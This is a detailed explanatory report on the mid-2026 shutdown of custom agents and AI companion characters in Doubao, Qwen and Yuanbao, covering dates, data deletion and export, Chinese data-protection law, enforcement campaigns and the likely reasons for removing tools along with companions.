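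If ByteDance turned off Doubao's agents at the very start of July 15, they may never have operated under the Measures. If it turned them off later that day, Article 20 probably applied, and a notice 12 days earlier would satisfy it. So neither ByteDance nor Alibaba seems to have broken this rule, but the rule requires so little that compliance doesn't show that the warning was adequate.

Article 10 requires providers to define safety requirements for every stage of a service, including its termination. A regulator might one day read this as a stricter duty to plan for users who depend on a character, for example by closing the service gradually or pointing people to support. But the article does not specify these steps, and it was not in force when the companies wrote their notices.

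### Did the features go offline on time?

甄 reported on July 4 that Tencent had taken down Yuanbao's agent service on June 30, and later coverage repeats the date.

The evidence for Doubao and Qwen is less direct. At 8 p.m. on July 15, 每日经济新闻 published a long article on the first day of the Measures. It treats the closures as already under way and includes an interview with Xue Jun, a Peking University law professor, about their effects. But for Doubao and Qwen it relies on the earlier announcements and does not describe what users saw in the apps that evening. The July 10 stage is even less certain, because MLex's article from that day mentioned only July 15 for Qwen.

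Both companies probably shut their features on July 15 as planned. They had announced the date to a very large number of users, and those protesting would have welcomed a late reprieve. It is less clear whether every user-made Qwen agent stopped working on July 10 or some lasted until the final closure on July 15.

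## What was deleted, and what could users save?

The three companies handled users' records differently when they shut down the characters. ByteDance let Doubao users view and save their agents' settings and past conversations until October 15, three months after the shutdown. Alibaba ended access to a Qwen agent's records on the day the agent closed, and Tencent apparently did the same in Yuanbao. Only Alibaba explicitly said it would delete the data. None of the announcements shows when, or whether, the conversations were deleted from the companies' servers.

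The table uses the dates the companies announced.

| App | Character stops replying | Records viewable until | What the company said it would do with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | June 30 | June 30 | "Clear" the conversations under its data-handling rules |
| Qwen, humanlike and user-made agents | July 10 | July 10 | Delete the data under laws and regulations |
| Qwen, all other agents | July 15 | July 15 | Nothing reported beyond the loss of access |
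| Doubao | July 15 | October 15 | "Process" the data under its privacy policy |

### Losing the character, the records and the data

Suppose the user who made Yichen, the invented virtual boyfriend, had built him on Doubao. He would have stopped replying on July 15, but she could have opened their old chats through October 15. After that, ByteDance might still have held copies in its main database or in backups, and she would have had no way to check.

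On Qwen, she would have lost Yichen and the chats together. According to IT之家, Alibaba said it would then delete the data "in accordance with laws and regulations", but gave no date. This was in the notice about humanlike and user-made agents, and 每日经济新闻 reported no equivalent in the reminder about the whole agent service. Alibaba probably applied the same policy to both groups, since it would have had little reason to keep chats with its own tool-type agents for longer.

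甄 reported that Tencent used the verb *qingli* (清理), "clear" or "clean up", which is less definite than Alibaba's *shanchu* (删除), "delete". How much Tencent erased would depend on its data-handling rules.

Doubao's long window was better for people who wanted to keep their conversations. Someone who had told a character about an affair or an illness might have preferred Alibaba's approach, if Alibaba deleted the conversations promptly.

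### Was everything "permanently deleted"?

*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, said that all related Doubao data would be "permanently deleted on October 15". ByteDance did not say this in its notice.

Ma and Zhang credit stcn.com, the website of the financial newspaper Securities Times. The claim likely comes from the newspaper's article *就在本月15日！豆包、千问：智能体功能将下线*, which paraphrased the notice as saying that ByteDance would "uniformly clear" all the data on October 15. A shorter item posted on the same site that morning stays much closer to the notice. It said that after October 15, Doubao would "process" the data under its privacy policy, and users would no longer be able to view or recover them in Doubao. The wording thus changed from "process" to "clear" and then to "permanently delete".

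The notice uses the verb *chuli* (处理), which is also a legal term. Article 4 of China's Personal Information Protection Law defines the *chuli* of personal information to include collecting, storing, using and deleting it. ByteDance's wording could therefore mean erasing the conversations or keeping some of them. ByteDance probably planned to delete most of the data, because the law pushes companies to do so, but it didn't promise this in the notice.

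TechNode made a different mistake. It reported that "the platforms" would let users view their settings and chats during a transition period and would process the data after October 15, but this was true only of Doubao. A Qwen user who relied on that report and waited until August to save their data would have found nothing left. Lv also merged the two policies, writing that both companies would clear the data "after a certain period".

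### What happened on October 15?

The deadline still stood the day before. The technology outlet ifanr (2026), in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去*, reminded Doubao users that ByteDance would keep their data until "tomorrow", October 15. (The article appeared online at noon on the 15th, so some readers had only hours left.)

No later report seems to have established whether ByteDance closed access on time, gave users longer or erased anything. Many users would have welcomed an extension, and it would probably have attracted some coverage, so access most likely ended as planned. The lack of coverage doesn't help determine whether ByteDance erased the chats, because users would see the same empty screen whether the company had deleted them or only hidden them.

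### How users could save their chats

ByteDance suggested that users take screenshots or export text with the app's share function. Doubao had no button for exporting everything at once, according to Liu Sixuan, Ren Xiaoning and Chen Yueqin (2026) in the Economic Observer article *你的聊天“搭子”即将下线，AI情感陪伴产品断连倒计时*. One user told the newspaper that she had talked to Doubao agents for more than a year and had perhaps tens of thousands of messages, which she had to scroll through and tick one by one to save.

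Saving 20,000 messages at one second each would take about five and a half hours. She could have made this easier by spreading it over the three-month window, at around 220 messages a day, or by saving only the conversations that mattered most to her.

Qwen's export menu was quicker in theory, but it required version 6.12.9 of the app or later, so some users had to update first. IT之家 described the instructions but didn't mention the file format or whether one export covered a user's whole history.

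The export option may also have been a late addition. On July 1, ifeng Tech's *千问功能重大调整，不再支持用户创建智能体* (2026) relayed a report that Qwen had stopped letting people create agents and would remove the humanlike ones before mid-July. The article mentioned copying and screenshots as ways to save them, but not export. It appeared nine days before July 10, so users who saw it that day had more than six days' warning.

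甄's report gives no export method for Yuanbao.

### Why a transcript doesn't bring the character back

A saved chat records what a character said, but the character's next reply would depend on several other parts of the system, most of which stayed with the company.

| Part of the character | Could the user keep it? |
|---|---|
| Persona text the user wrote | Yes, by copying it |
| Past conversations | Yes, as text or images |
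| Synthetic voice | No; at best, recordings of old replies |
| The company's hidden instructions and safety rules | No |
| Stored memory, such as summaries or a search index | No |
| The AI model | No |

Even the persona text was not always available. Alibaba's instructions for viewing an agent's settings covered only agents that users had made themselves. Users attached to a ready-made character may never have seen its persona text, and would have had to reconstruct it from the character's replies.

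A screenshot keeps the look of the chat, including the character's picture, but software has to convert the image to text before another app can readily use it. Exported text is easier to search and to paste elsewhere.

Pasting a few pages of Yichen's messages into a new app helps, because a language model tends to continue in the style of the text it receives. The new app would use his pet names, short sentences and teasing. In situations the pages don't cover, the new model reverts to its own default behavior. It may be more formal or give advice more often, and its safety rules may stop it from answering something the old Yichen would have answered.

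Memory is harder to copy. Suppose the user once told Yichen that she had left her umbrella on a train. When she mentions rain months later, the old app's memory system finds that exchange, and Yichen asks whether she has her umbrella this time. In the new app, she pastes in the whole history, and the software shortens it to a summary saying that she is an office worker who sleeps badly and likes to be teased. The summary leaves out the umbrella, so when she mentions rain, the new Yichen tells her to stay dry. It's a good reply, but she might notice that he has forgotten about the umbrella.

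According to ifanr, some Doubao users who rebuilt their characters in Maoxiang or other apps found that the voice, way of speaking and quality of memory had changed, and said that the character's persona had "collapsed". The article gives no figure for how many users noticed this, and others may have been satisfied.

Accounts differ slightly on what ByteDance let users transfer. Liu and colleagues write that users could move "some data" to Maoxiang, but not the memory of past conversations. According to IT之家, ByteDance's notice offered only new agents there, so the "data" may have been only settings that users copied by hand. In mid-July, a ByteDance employee told Liu and colleagues that the team still had to work out how to move user data, and ifanr's October article describes no way to transfer a complete character with its memory.

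Yicai's *豆包工作上线新功能，支持跨AI产品一键导入已有配置* (2026) reported that on October 14, the day before the Doubao deadline, ByteDance's office product Doubao Work added a one-click import for past conversations and "work memory" from tools such as ChatGPT. The import reads data stored on the user's own device. A similar tool for companions would have saved users a lot of copying, but the characters would still have sounded different because the import doesn't transfer the other company's model.

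A character could also have changed if it had stayed in its original app. A technology executive told Liu and colleagues that some companion companies had angered users by upgrading their models, because the users felt that the smarter character was no longer the same person.

### What the law required

The Personal Information Protection Law has been in force since November 2021, so it applied to all three closures. Under Article 47, a company must delete personal information without being asked if it stops providing the product or service, if the retention period has ended, or if it no longer needs the information for its original purpose. If the company does not, the user can demand deletion.

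ByteDance could argue that "the service" had not ended, because it closed one feature and kept Doubao running. That argument would be weak, because the company hardly needs Yichen's chat history to run a character it has switched off. It would have a better case for keeping the data if users had validly agreed to another purpose, such as improving its products. It could also easily defend holding the records until October 15 so that people could save them.

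The duty to delete has limits:

- If another law sets a retention period that has not expired, or deletion is technically difficult, the company may keep the data. It must then stop doing anything with them except storing and protecting them.
- Anonymised information falls outside the law, provided that nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. This would be hard to achieve with a year of intimate conversation, which is full of identifying details.
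- Deleting a chat log doesn't by itself change a model that a company has already trained on it. A person at ByteDance's cloud business told Liu and colleagues that the company had a model branch for emotional companionship, strengthened with large amounts of chat data. Their article doesn't specify whether any of this came from Doubao's custom agents.

Users also have a right under Article 45 to consult and copy their personal information, which the company must provide promptly. Article 50 requires companies to offer a convenient way to make such requests. A Doubao user with 20,000 messages could reasonably have argued that ticking each one was not convenient, and asked ByteDance for the complete file. It is unclear whether anyone made such a request.

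Article 45 also requires a company to provide a way to transfer a user's personal information to another company if the user asks and the request meets conditions set by the state. Under network data regulations that took effect in January 2025, the company must be able to verify the user's identity, and the information must be something the user agreed to provide or the company collected under a contract. The transfer must also be technically feasible and not harm other people's rights. A user might have invoked this right to move a chat history from Qwen to a rival app. The right would not cover the model or the company's hidden instructions, because they are not the user's personal information.

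What a user said about her job or health is clearly her personal information, but Yichen's replies and his invented biography are harder to classify. However, the Interim Measures let users copy and delete chat records, which would naturally include both sides of the conversation.

Like the duty to announce a shutdown, this right took effect too late to cover most of the closures. Doubao users may have had a claim under it, since ByteDance kept their chats for three months after the Measures took effect. But ByteDance had stopped offering the characters by then, and it is unclear whether a company that only stores old chats still counts as a provider of the service.

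## What stayed available in the three companies' assistants?

Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao kept ordinary chat and the companies' own task agents, which gained new functions over the same months. The tutors, writing aids and other tools in the agent sections disappeared along with the companions, although the rules exempt such tools. As of early December 2026, none of the three companies appears to have brought these tools back. A user could still paste a character's description into the ordinary chatbot, but no one seems to have published a test of how well that works.

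### Ordinary chat

According to the blog post *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents*, people could still open any of the three apps, ask questions and get help with writing, although some headlines had led people to think the AI chat would stop working. The post dates from July 4, before Doubao and Qwen had closed their agents, so it was partly a forecast for those two apps. But it fits the companies' notices, which covered only the agents, and ByteDance and Tencent both kept adding functions to their apps.

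A person who asked Doubao for recipes in the ordinary chat window would have noticed no change. Someone who had made a recipe agent lost it, but could still get recipes from the same app.

### Did the companies spare productivity agents?

The three companies kept their own task products, but they removed custom agents from their apps, including tools as well as companions. The Next Web's conclusion that in China "the companions go first and the workers stay" fairly describes what the rules cover and what happened to the companies' own task products, but not what happened to the custom agents.

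Several Chinese reports agree that the removals went beyond companion agents. 甄 called the removal "one-size-fits-all" because it included tool-type agents in all three apps. The Wallstreetcn article *豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (Bao Yilong, 2026) listed personal assistants and specialised tools among the agents affected on Doubao and Qwen. Liu and colleagues wrote that ByteDance and Alibaba were closing all consumer access to agents.

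吕 described the closures more narrowly, as affecting humanlike characters that users had made. If that is right, tools made by ByteDance or Alibaba could have stayed available. The broader account is more likely, because Alibaba's July 15 reminder covered Qwen's whole agent service and ByteDance removed Doubao's entire agent section.

The table shows what happened to each kind of feature, using the announced dates.

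| Feature | Yuanbao | Qwen | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| Companions | Removed June 30 | Removed July 10 | Removed July 15 |
| User-made tutors and tools | Removed June 30 | Removed July 10 | Removed July 15 |
| Company-made tutors and tools | Probably removed June 30 | Removed July 15 | Removed July 15 |
| The company's own task functions | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

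On Qwen, a grammar checker made by a user was due to close on the same day as the virtual boyfriends, five days before any grammar checker made by Alibaba.

A check on the last day, July 15, supports this reading. Cheng Liang (2026) looked at both apps that afternoon for the Beijing News report *告别“赛博恋人”？*. Qwen's agent section still opened and its recommended functions still worked, although a pop-up warned of the shutdown. Those functions were probably the company-made tools that Alibaba had left running after July 10. The report doesn't describe Qwen's agent section that evening.

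In Doubao, users could also still open the recommended agents that afternoon, but could no longer create new ones. By the evening, the agent section had disappeared from the bottom of the app. Ziniu News (2026), in *把逝去亲人“留”在AI里的人*, reported that one user's character, modelled on her late grandfather, stopped replying on July 15. The chat showed only a notice that the AI character function was offline. These two reports are the best evidence that ByteDance closed the feature on time.

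After the section was removed, Doubao users also had no obvious way to reach the company-made tutors. ByteDance may have rebuilt some of them as ordinary functions elsewhere in the app, but no report seems to describe this.

There is less evidence for Yuanbao, because 甄 doesn't specify which agents Tencent had made itself. A picture caption in Yang Liu's (2026) Southern Metropolis Daily report, *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务*, dates the notice to mid-June, so Yuanbao users probably had about two weeks' warning.

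None of these reports gives the number of tools that disappeared, so it is unclear what share of the removed agents they made up.

Many of the tools would have been fairly easy to replace. The person who made Ms Zhou, the invented English tutor, could have pasted her description into an ordinary chat and asked the chatbot to correct one mistake at a time. But the tutor would no longer have had a separate memory, so the lessons might have got mixed up with the user's other chats. Students who had found Ms Zhou in the public gallery would have had to write their own tutor description or practise English with the ordinary chatbot.

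### The companies' own task agents

All three companies were expanding their task agents while they closed the custom ones.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| June 3 | Alibaba | Opened Qwen to outside companies' agents |
| June 5 | Tencent | Presented a business version of WorkBuddy |
| By June 13 | ByteDance | Widely released a free task mode in Doubao |
| July 6 | Tencent | Put its Hy3 model into Yuanbao |
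| August 25 | ByteDance | Launched Doubao Work |
| September 14 | ByteDance | Launched a consumer version of Doubao's phone assistant |
| By November 26 | ByteDance | Launched Xiaodou, a personal assistant |
| By December 3 | ByteDance | Opened "AI coworkers" in Doubao Work to businesses |

**Alibaba.** From June 3, any outside company or developer could apply to connect an agent or a "skill" to Qwen. A skill is usually a packaged set of instructions for one kind of task. Bao reports that Luckin Coffee, KFC, the drinks chain Mixue and China Eastern Airlines were among the first to test the service. Qwen was gaining agents from large businesses just before it lost the ones made by its users. Alibaba later combined three workplace tools, QoderWork, Wukong and MuleRun, into Qwen Office, according to *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* (Lv, 2026).

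**Tencent.** WorkBuddy is a workspace where an AI agent does office tasks. In its June announcement, Tencent (2026) described a version for businesses and a link to its online documents that would let people and agents work on the same file. It called WorkBuddy one of China's most widely used productivity agents by daily users but gave no user count.

On July 6, Tencent released the final version of Hy3, an AI model it had improved for agent tasks, and immediately added it to Yuanbao. The headline of Caixin's *Tencent Launches Final Hunyuan 3 Model With Free AI-Agent Feature* (2026) suggests that the release came with a free agent function. If that function was in Yuanbao, its users gained an "agent" six days after losing the different features that were also called "agents". Tencent reported that Hy3 completed 90% of tasks across several of its internal applications, but this figure doesn't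 show how often it succeeds at the tasks Yuanbao users give it.

ByteDance launched a task mode in Doubao about three weeks before the shutdown notice. The technology outlet 雷科技 tried it overnight and reported in *豆包任务模式深夜上线！国产 AI Agent 要卷到普通用户了？* (2026) that it was free and that most users could see a prompt for it on Doubao's home page.

According to Lv, Doubao Work, a separate office product, can break a job into steps, call on other software and, with the user's permission, operate a computer across several programs. The phone assistant handles more everyday errands. *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a car to the office. The assistant confirms the usual address, picks a type of vehicle and starts the order.

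ByteDance also kept its agent-building platform, Coze. Lv pointed out on July 4 that people could still make humanlike agents there and in Maoxiang. A Doubao user willing to learn a more complicated tool might therefore have rebuilt a lost tutor or companion on Coze. It is unclear whether ByteDance restricted such characters there after July 15. In August, Lv reported that the Coze team would become part of the Doubao business.

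### Why did Kimi and Wenxin remove nothing?

According to the blog post mentioned earlier, two other well-known Chinese chatbots, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan, did not follow the three big apps because neither had a public gallery of user-made characters in its main app. Kimi's agents all carried out tasks, according to the post, and Baidu had already moved its companion product into a separate app, Yuexia.

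This is plausible, but the post cites no source, and no stronger source seems to confirm it. The post also dates from early July, so it can't show whether either company changed its product later.

### Have the removed agents come back?

Zhen asked whether the companies would restore tool-type agents. Alibaba and Tencent had not answered when the report appeared on July 4, and no later answer seems to be public.

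At the time, there were good reasons to expect the removed features to return at least partly. According to Trivium China, the removal from Qwen would last until Alibaba had worked out how to comply with the rules. The experts Cui Shuang interviewed for Science and Technology Daily all thought custom agents remained an important direction for general AI assistants. One of them, Huang Wenhong, expected companies to sort agents into categories and review them before publication, instead of letting anyone publish freely.

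The blog post also predicted that tools would return first because they were exempt. It argued that if even the tools did not return, this would show that the companies no longer wanted any user-made agents.

Nearly five months after the July 15 shutdown, there seem to be no reports that Doubao, Qwen or Yuanbao has restored user-made characters or tools. A full return would probably have made the news, since the removal attracted so much coverage. A few ready-made tutors could have reappeared without anyone writing about them.

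The tools' long absence is some evidence for the blog post's darker reading, but it doesn't prove it. Building a review system for millions of agents could easily take longer than five months, and the companies may have decided that ordinary chat already does most of what the tools did.

ByteDance has brought back something similar for businesses. TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work's AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026) describes shared agents that companies can create, each with a name, a department and a manager. Employees give them tasks in chats, documents and meetings on Feishu, ByteDance's workplace platform. The agents can edit spreadsheets, schedule meetings, send company emails and, with authorisation, update customer records. ByteDance reported that more than 1,000 companies had connected to the service.

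Like Ms Zhou, these coworkers are custom agents with names, but they are a product for employers and would be of little use to a student who wants a tutor back. ByteDance presents them as a way to get office work done, and each agent has to go through an approval process before it is added to an organisation.

### Can the ordinary chatbot act as a companion?

In Cui Shuang's article, Sang Jitao linked the shutdown to custom agents' long-term memory and set roles. An ordinary chatbot can usually take on a role if the user asks.

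The user who lost Yichen, the invented virtual boyfriend, could paste his description into a normal Doubao chat, much as the app had probably done for her automatically, and ask for replies in his voice. For an evening, the imitation might be quite good, but it could fail in several ways:

- ByteDance's hidden instructions to the chatbot may tell it to refuse to play a romantic partner, or to drop the role when the conversation becomes intimate.
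- In a long chat, the description may drop out of the model's input, and Yichen would start to sound like an ordinary assistant until the user pasted it again.
- The ordinary chat may not offer the same voice, which would matter to someone like the woman in the Ziniu News report, who had picked one close to her grandfather's.

Nobody seems to have tested this in the three apps after July 15 and published the results. A simple test would be to give each app the same partner description, continue the chat for a few weeks, and record when the chatbot refused, forgot the role or warned the user about dependence.

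The closest evidence is indirect. Liu and colleagues wrote that users could coax even a tool-type agent into becoming an emotional partner. They described this as a risk for the companies to manage, but didn't show how often it happens. The same could happen with an ordinary chatbot, which also adapts to what a user writes.

Newer assistants may also offer more of the memory that ordinary chat lacks. In September, ByteDance was testing Xiaodou internally as a separate app, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly tests standalone Doubao personal assistant app* (2026). By November 26 it had launched the product, which has long-term memory and can act without waiting for instructions.

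In a review published that day, *豆包加入个人助理之战*, ifanr argued that a good personal assistant has to get to know its user over hundreds or thousands of casual conversations. People tell a chatbot things that a shopping app would never learn, for example that they want to change jobs but are afraid of losing their income. Leaving becomes harder as the assistant gets to know them better.

That is also a large part of what users valued in a companion, although ByteDance built Xiaodou to run errands. It is unclear whether Xiaodou would play the role of a user's boyfriend.

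## Why did the companies remove whole features rather than only the companions?

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have not explained why they removed language tutors and writing aids along with virtual partners. The Interim Measures didn't require this, since they exempt tools and allow companions for adults. The most likely reason is that separating companions from tools would have been expensive and legally risky, and the feature probably earned too little to justify the effort. This is an inference from the timing, the rules and the views of outside experts.

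### What the companies said

In their notices, ByteDance cited only "product function adjustments" and Alibaba "function upgrade and maintenance". Alibaba's explanation is less credible, because an upgrade normally produces a better version of the feature, and Qwen's user-made agents have apparently not returned.

Alibaba, though, very likely wrote its notice with the Interim Measures in mind. 每日经济新闻 reported that the notice set the July 10 date for "humanlike interactive agents" as well as user-made ones. The Chinese phrase for "humanlike interaction", *nirenhua hudong* (拟人化互动), is also in the title of the Measures.

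The companies' notices, as quoted in the press, do not cite the Measures or say that the companies had no time to complete their safety assessments. The blog post *Doubao, Qwen, and Yuanbao Took Down Their Agents* says that all three companies did both publicly.

Commentators have proposed six main explanations, and several could be true at once. The table gives a documented fact behind each and shows whether the explanation would account for why the companies removed tools as well as companions.

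| Explanation | Documented fact | Would it explain removing tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear law | Detailed standards were still missing on July 15 | Only tools that might turn into companions |
| Compliance work | The Measures require crisis response, age checks and dependence warnings | Not by itself, since tools are exempt |
| Difficulty of review | Doubao users had made over 8 million agents by about May 2024 | Yes, if users made them |
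| Enforcement pressure | Shanghai reported removing over 14,000 unlawful agents | Yes, if users made them |
| Cost | Doubao and Qwen offered agents to a mass audience; their costs and revenue are not public | Yes |
| Containment | ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang | Partly |

### Unclear law

Xue Jun, the Peking University law professor, told 每日经济新闻 that the companies closed the features mainly because compliance costs were high and the risks were uncertain. Xue said that people disagree about what counts as "emotional", and that the vague definition of the regulated services made companies prefer a blanket suspension to risking a violation.

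The Measures provide for regulation by category and level of risk, but when 吕 reported on the closures on July 4, the authorities had published neither detailed standards nor a plan for applying them. In the Economic Information Daily article *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), published on July 15, Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, was still calling for supporting standards and more detailed supervision.

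The gap remained in late November, when Ma Yufei (2026), a postdoctoral researcher in law at Renmin University, wrote in the Legal Daily article *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* that there was no accepted way to measure "excessively catering" to users. A company can count hours of use, messages per day, emotional words or late-night chats, but these are only indirect signs of it. According to Ma Yufei, the only mandatory national standard in this field covers the labelling of AI-generated content, and the others are voluntary.

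Trivium China reported that Alibaba took Qwen's agents offline until it could work out how to comply. If so, Alibaba would have had little more official guidance in November than in July.

Just Security notes that the rules leave much of the judgment about "sustained emotional interaction" to providers. This uncertainty gives companies a reason to remove too much. If Alibaba had kept a tutor that regulators later classed as a companion, it could have faced an order to stop the service or trouble with app stores, whereas removing a harmless tutor only annoyed some users.

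However, uncertainty about the rules doesn't explain every removal. A grammar checker that carries nothing over between conversations clearly isn't a companion. Alibaba also kept some of Qwen's recommended functions running for five days after July 10, so it could apparently separate at least some tools from the rest, but it planned to close those too. ByteDance kept offering characters in Maoxiang under the same unclear rules, so the uncertainty didn't make companion services impossible to run, though it probably made the companies more cautious.

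### The work of compliance

The companies would also have had to add new safeguards to general assistants. MLex said they were grappling with "complex compliance requirements". According to the blog post, most companion products had never included the safeguards the Measures require, and building them would have taken a long time.

Age checks are hard to do well because a single check at registration may not be enough. Xue said that providers should check again if an adult account shows signs of belonging to a child. 每日经济新闻 describes a 2025 case in which an AI chat app kept sending sexual content to a girl after she told it she was 10. A useful safeguard would have had to detect what she wrote and act on it.

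Crisis response is harder still, because the company needs software that can tell a joke from a suicide threat, up-to-date contact details, and people who know what to do when an alert comes in. ByteDance would have needed all of this for Doubao, an app that most people opened for reasons other than companionship.

It is less clear that the companies ran out of time, since the draft appeared 200 days before the Measures took effect. According to Chinese media reports cited by Just Security, Maoxiang already had a review and anti-addiction system, so ByteDance would not have been starting from nothing. It may have decided that a second system for Doubao was not worth building.

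Compliance work explains the loss of the exempt tools only if the companies couldn't reliably sort them from the companions.

### Could anyone have reviewed the agents?

People in the industry told 吕 that a general assistant with huge numbers of user-made agents for all kinds of purposes could not meet a standard of full review. *豆包、千问等头部AI平台关停C端智能体功能，B端智能体或迎来新发展* (文, 2026) quotes an analyst who makes a similar argument and adds that rebuilding the risk controls would have cost too much.

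Checking the descriptions of Doubao's 8 million agents would have been a large but manageable job. At one minute each, it would take about 133,000 hours. A team of 1,000 people working eight hours a day could finish in about 17 working days. According to the blog post, the video site Bilibili had more than 2,000 moderators in 2022, so a team of 1,000 is realistic for a large Chinese platform.

The main problem is reviewing the conversations, because an agent produces new replies for every user, while a moderator only has to check a video once. The blog post gives the example of a study companion that looks harmless in its description, although nobody can know what it will be discussing after 30 rounds of chat. If a million people a day each had a conversation that took five minutes to read, reviewing one day's chats would take about 83,000 hours and require more than 10,000 full-time reviewers.

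To show how quickly the work grows, the blog post multiplies the number of agents by the number of possible conversations. With ten possible user messages per round, one agent could have 10³⁰ different 30-round conversations. This exaggerates the difficulty, because a company only has to monitor the conversations people actually have, and their number grows roughly in line with use.

Software can also scan conversations and pass a small share to reviewers, so companies don't need people to read every chat. In a report on a national clean-up campaign, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, the CAC (2026) praised the AI company Zhipu for cross-checking difficult cases, such as conversations in which the user's intention reverses over several turns.

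The unclear law matters most when companies have to decide what their software should detect. Software can recognise an explicit sexual message fairly easily, but emotional dependence may develop over months of messages that are each innocent. Ma Yufei argues that reviewing single replies misses the persona and the relationship, and that a character's accumulated memory can give it a power to manipulate the user that later content checks are unlikely to detect.

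In a lawsuit against the American company Character.AI, a parent alleged that a 14-year-old boy had become attached to a character and repeatedly mentioned suicide to it before his death, and that the service gave no protective warning. According to the blog post, the character came from *Game of Thrones*. A reviewer who saw only a description of a fantasy character would have had little reason to expect what the parent alleged.

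Sorting errors would also have mattered at Doubao's scale. The distinction between tools and companions is vague, and even software that sorted agents with 99% accuracy would have put 80,000 of the 8 million in the wrong group. A correctly sorted agent could still need reclassifying later because, as Liu and colleagues noted, users can coax a tool into acting as a partner.

The difficulty of reviewing user-made tools is one of the better explanations for their removal. It is a weaker explanation for the removal of tools the companies had made themselves, because there were presumably far fewer of these and the companies already knew what was in them. Users could also come to treat a company-made tutor as a confidant, but they could do the same with the ordinary chatbot, which all three companies kept.

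### Enforcement before July 15

Regulators were already removing agents when the companies announced their closures. On June 26, Shanghai's internet regulator said it had removed more than 14,000 unlawful agents. MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026) reports that between May 13 and June 26, the authorities told 17 major platforms to review themselves, removed or blocked more than 4.87 million pieces of illegal AI-related content, and closed over 18,000 accounts.

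The number of agents was about five times higher than in a similar campaign the year before. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reported about 2,700 for a period that began in late April and also lasted roughly six weeks. Stricter enforcement could explain the increase, but so could growth in the total number of agents.

The Shanghai regulator also briefed nearly 100 important platforms on the Interim Measures. According to 每日经济新闻, it pressed companies to verify minors' identities and to guard against emotional dependence and inducing users to spend. This briefing is the most direct link between the campaign and companion features, although it is unclear whether ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent attended.

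Shanghai's regulator is not the home regulator of any of the three. ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, Alibaba in Hangzhou and Tencent in Shenzhen. But the Shanghai campaign was part of a national one, and the CAC's report describes work in all three places:

- Beijing's regulator took down a group of unlawful AI apps and accounts.
- Zhejiang's, which covers Hangzhou, ordered improvements to the review of AI models and their training data.
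- Guangdong's, which covers Shenzhen, used technical checks, on-site supervision and formal warnings.

In a July 6 report, the CAC named Alibaba as a company that had improved its filtering, and did not mention ByteDance or Tencent. All three had already announced the closures, so the report can't have prompted them.

The report also gives a national total of over 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products removed. This looks odd beside Shanghai's figure of over 14,000 agents, because one city would then account for nearly all the removals in China. The two counts may use different dates or definitions. Adding them would probably count Shanghai's removals twice.

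Bao wrote that people in the industry widely saw the closures as a way to deal with compliance risks in advance. That seems reasonable. The gambling and undressing agents in the Shanghai campaign were more like tools than companions, so a company worried about what its users had built would have reduced its risk only slightly by removing just the companions.

The CAC's first phase concentrated on unregistered AI models, weak safety filters, poisoned data and missing labels rather than on companions. The CAC planned to address harm to minors in the second phase, along with problems such as false information and impersonation. No public order required Doubao, Qwen or Yuanbao to close their agents.

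### Cost and low revenue

Some commentators think the companies had commercial reasons to drop the feature. Liu Dingding, an internet commentator, told Ma and Zhang that the companies may have wanted to spend less on businesses with limited commercial prospects, as well as to prevent third parties from abusing agents. Bao cites analysts who say chats with humanlike characters are frequent, scattered and short, so they use a lot of computing power and each brings in little money.

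Liu and colleagues report that, in the wider companion industry, if a company excludes people who mainly want sexual content, at most about 30% of the remaining new users return the next day. Few are willing to pay, and most settle on two or three characters. One founder, whose overseas companion app had 100,000 monthly users, closed the business in 2025 because subscription revenue covered advertising but not development and staff.

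However, a single user's text chats may have been cheap. According to Liu and colleagues, 100 million tokens of text-only chat once cost only tens of yuan. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) Suppose a devoted user received 10,000 replies in a year, and the model processed 5,000 tokens for each. At 50 yuan per 100 million tokens, those 50 million tokens would cost around 25 yuan (under $4). Voices, pictures and video cost much more, and even text would be a noticeable expense for a company with millions of such users.

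The blog post's figures for Doubao are much less believable. It claims that the app costs 1.3 to 2.4 billion yuan a day to run and earns less than 1 million. Even the lower cost would be about $70 billion a year, and the post cites no source. The figures also cover the whole app, so they wouldn't show what the agents cost even if they were accurate.

The blog post has a better argument, based on OpenAI's store for custom versions of ChatGPT. According to the post, the store had 3 million entries, but only about 159,000 were public and active. If this is roughly right, user-made galleries also struggled in a market without China's rules. The post concludes that the Measures gave the Chinese companies a plausible reason to drop a failing product.

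That could be partly true, but a company looking for an excuse would normally cite the rules, and neither ByteDance nor Alibaba mentioned them in its notice. Cost also can't easily explain the timing. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are competitors, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if all three had independently given up on agents for commercial reasons in the 15 days up to July 15.

If the agents were worth little to the companies, that would help explain why Alibaba closed even its own tools. A company that expected agents to become a major business would have had good reason to pay for sorting them and adding safeguards, but the companies were turning to office products. Doubao's first paid features, launched in late June, were aimed mainly at office work and other complex tasks, according to 每日经济新闻.

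Closing the feature wouldn't necessarily have saved much computing power. Someone who loses a recipe agent can ask the ordinary chatbot for recipes, and ByteDance still has to run a character that a user rebuilds in Maoxiang.

### Protecting the main app

A problem with one virtual girlfriend could have affected all of Doubao, an app with hundreds of millions of users, which gave ByteDance another reason to move companions out of it. Chen Yuli (2026) argues in *别想用软色情做智能体的跳板*, an analysis for the business outlet Huxiu, that a general assistant has to look clean and trustworthy to everybody. A widely shared screenshot of a sexualised character could damage trust in the whole product. The rules added a legal risk to the whole app, since app stores can suspend or remove an app that breaks them.

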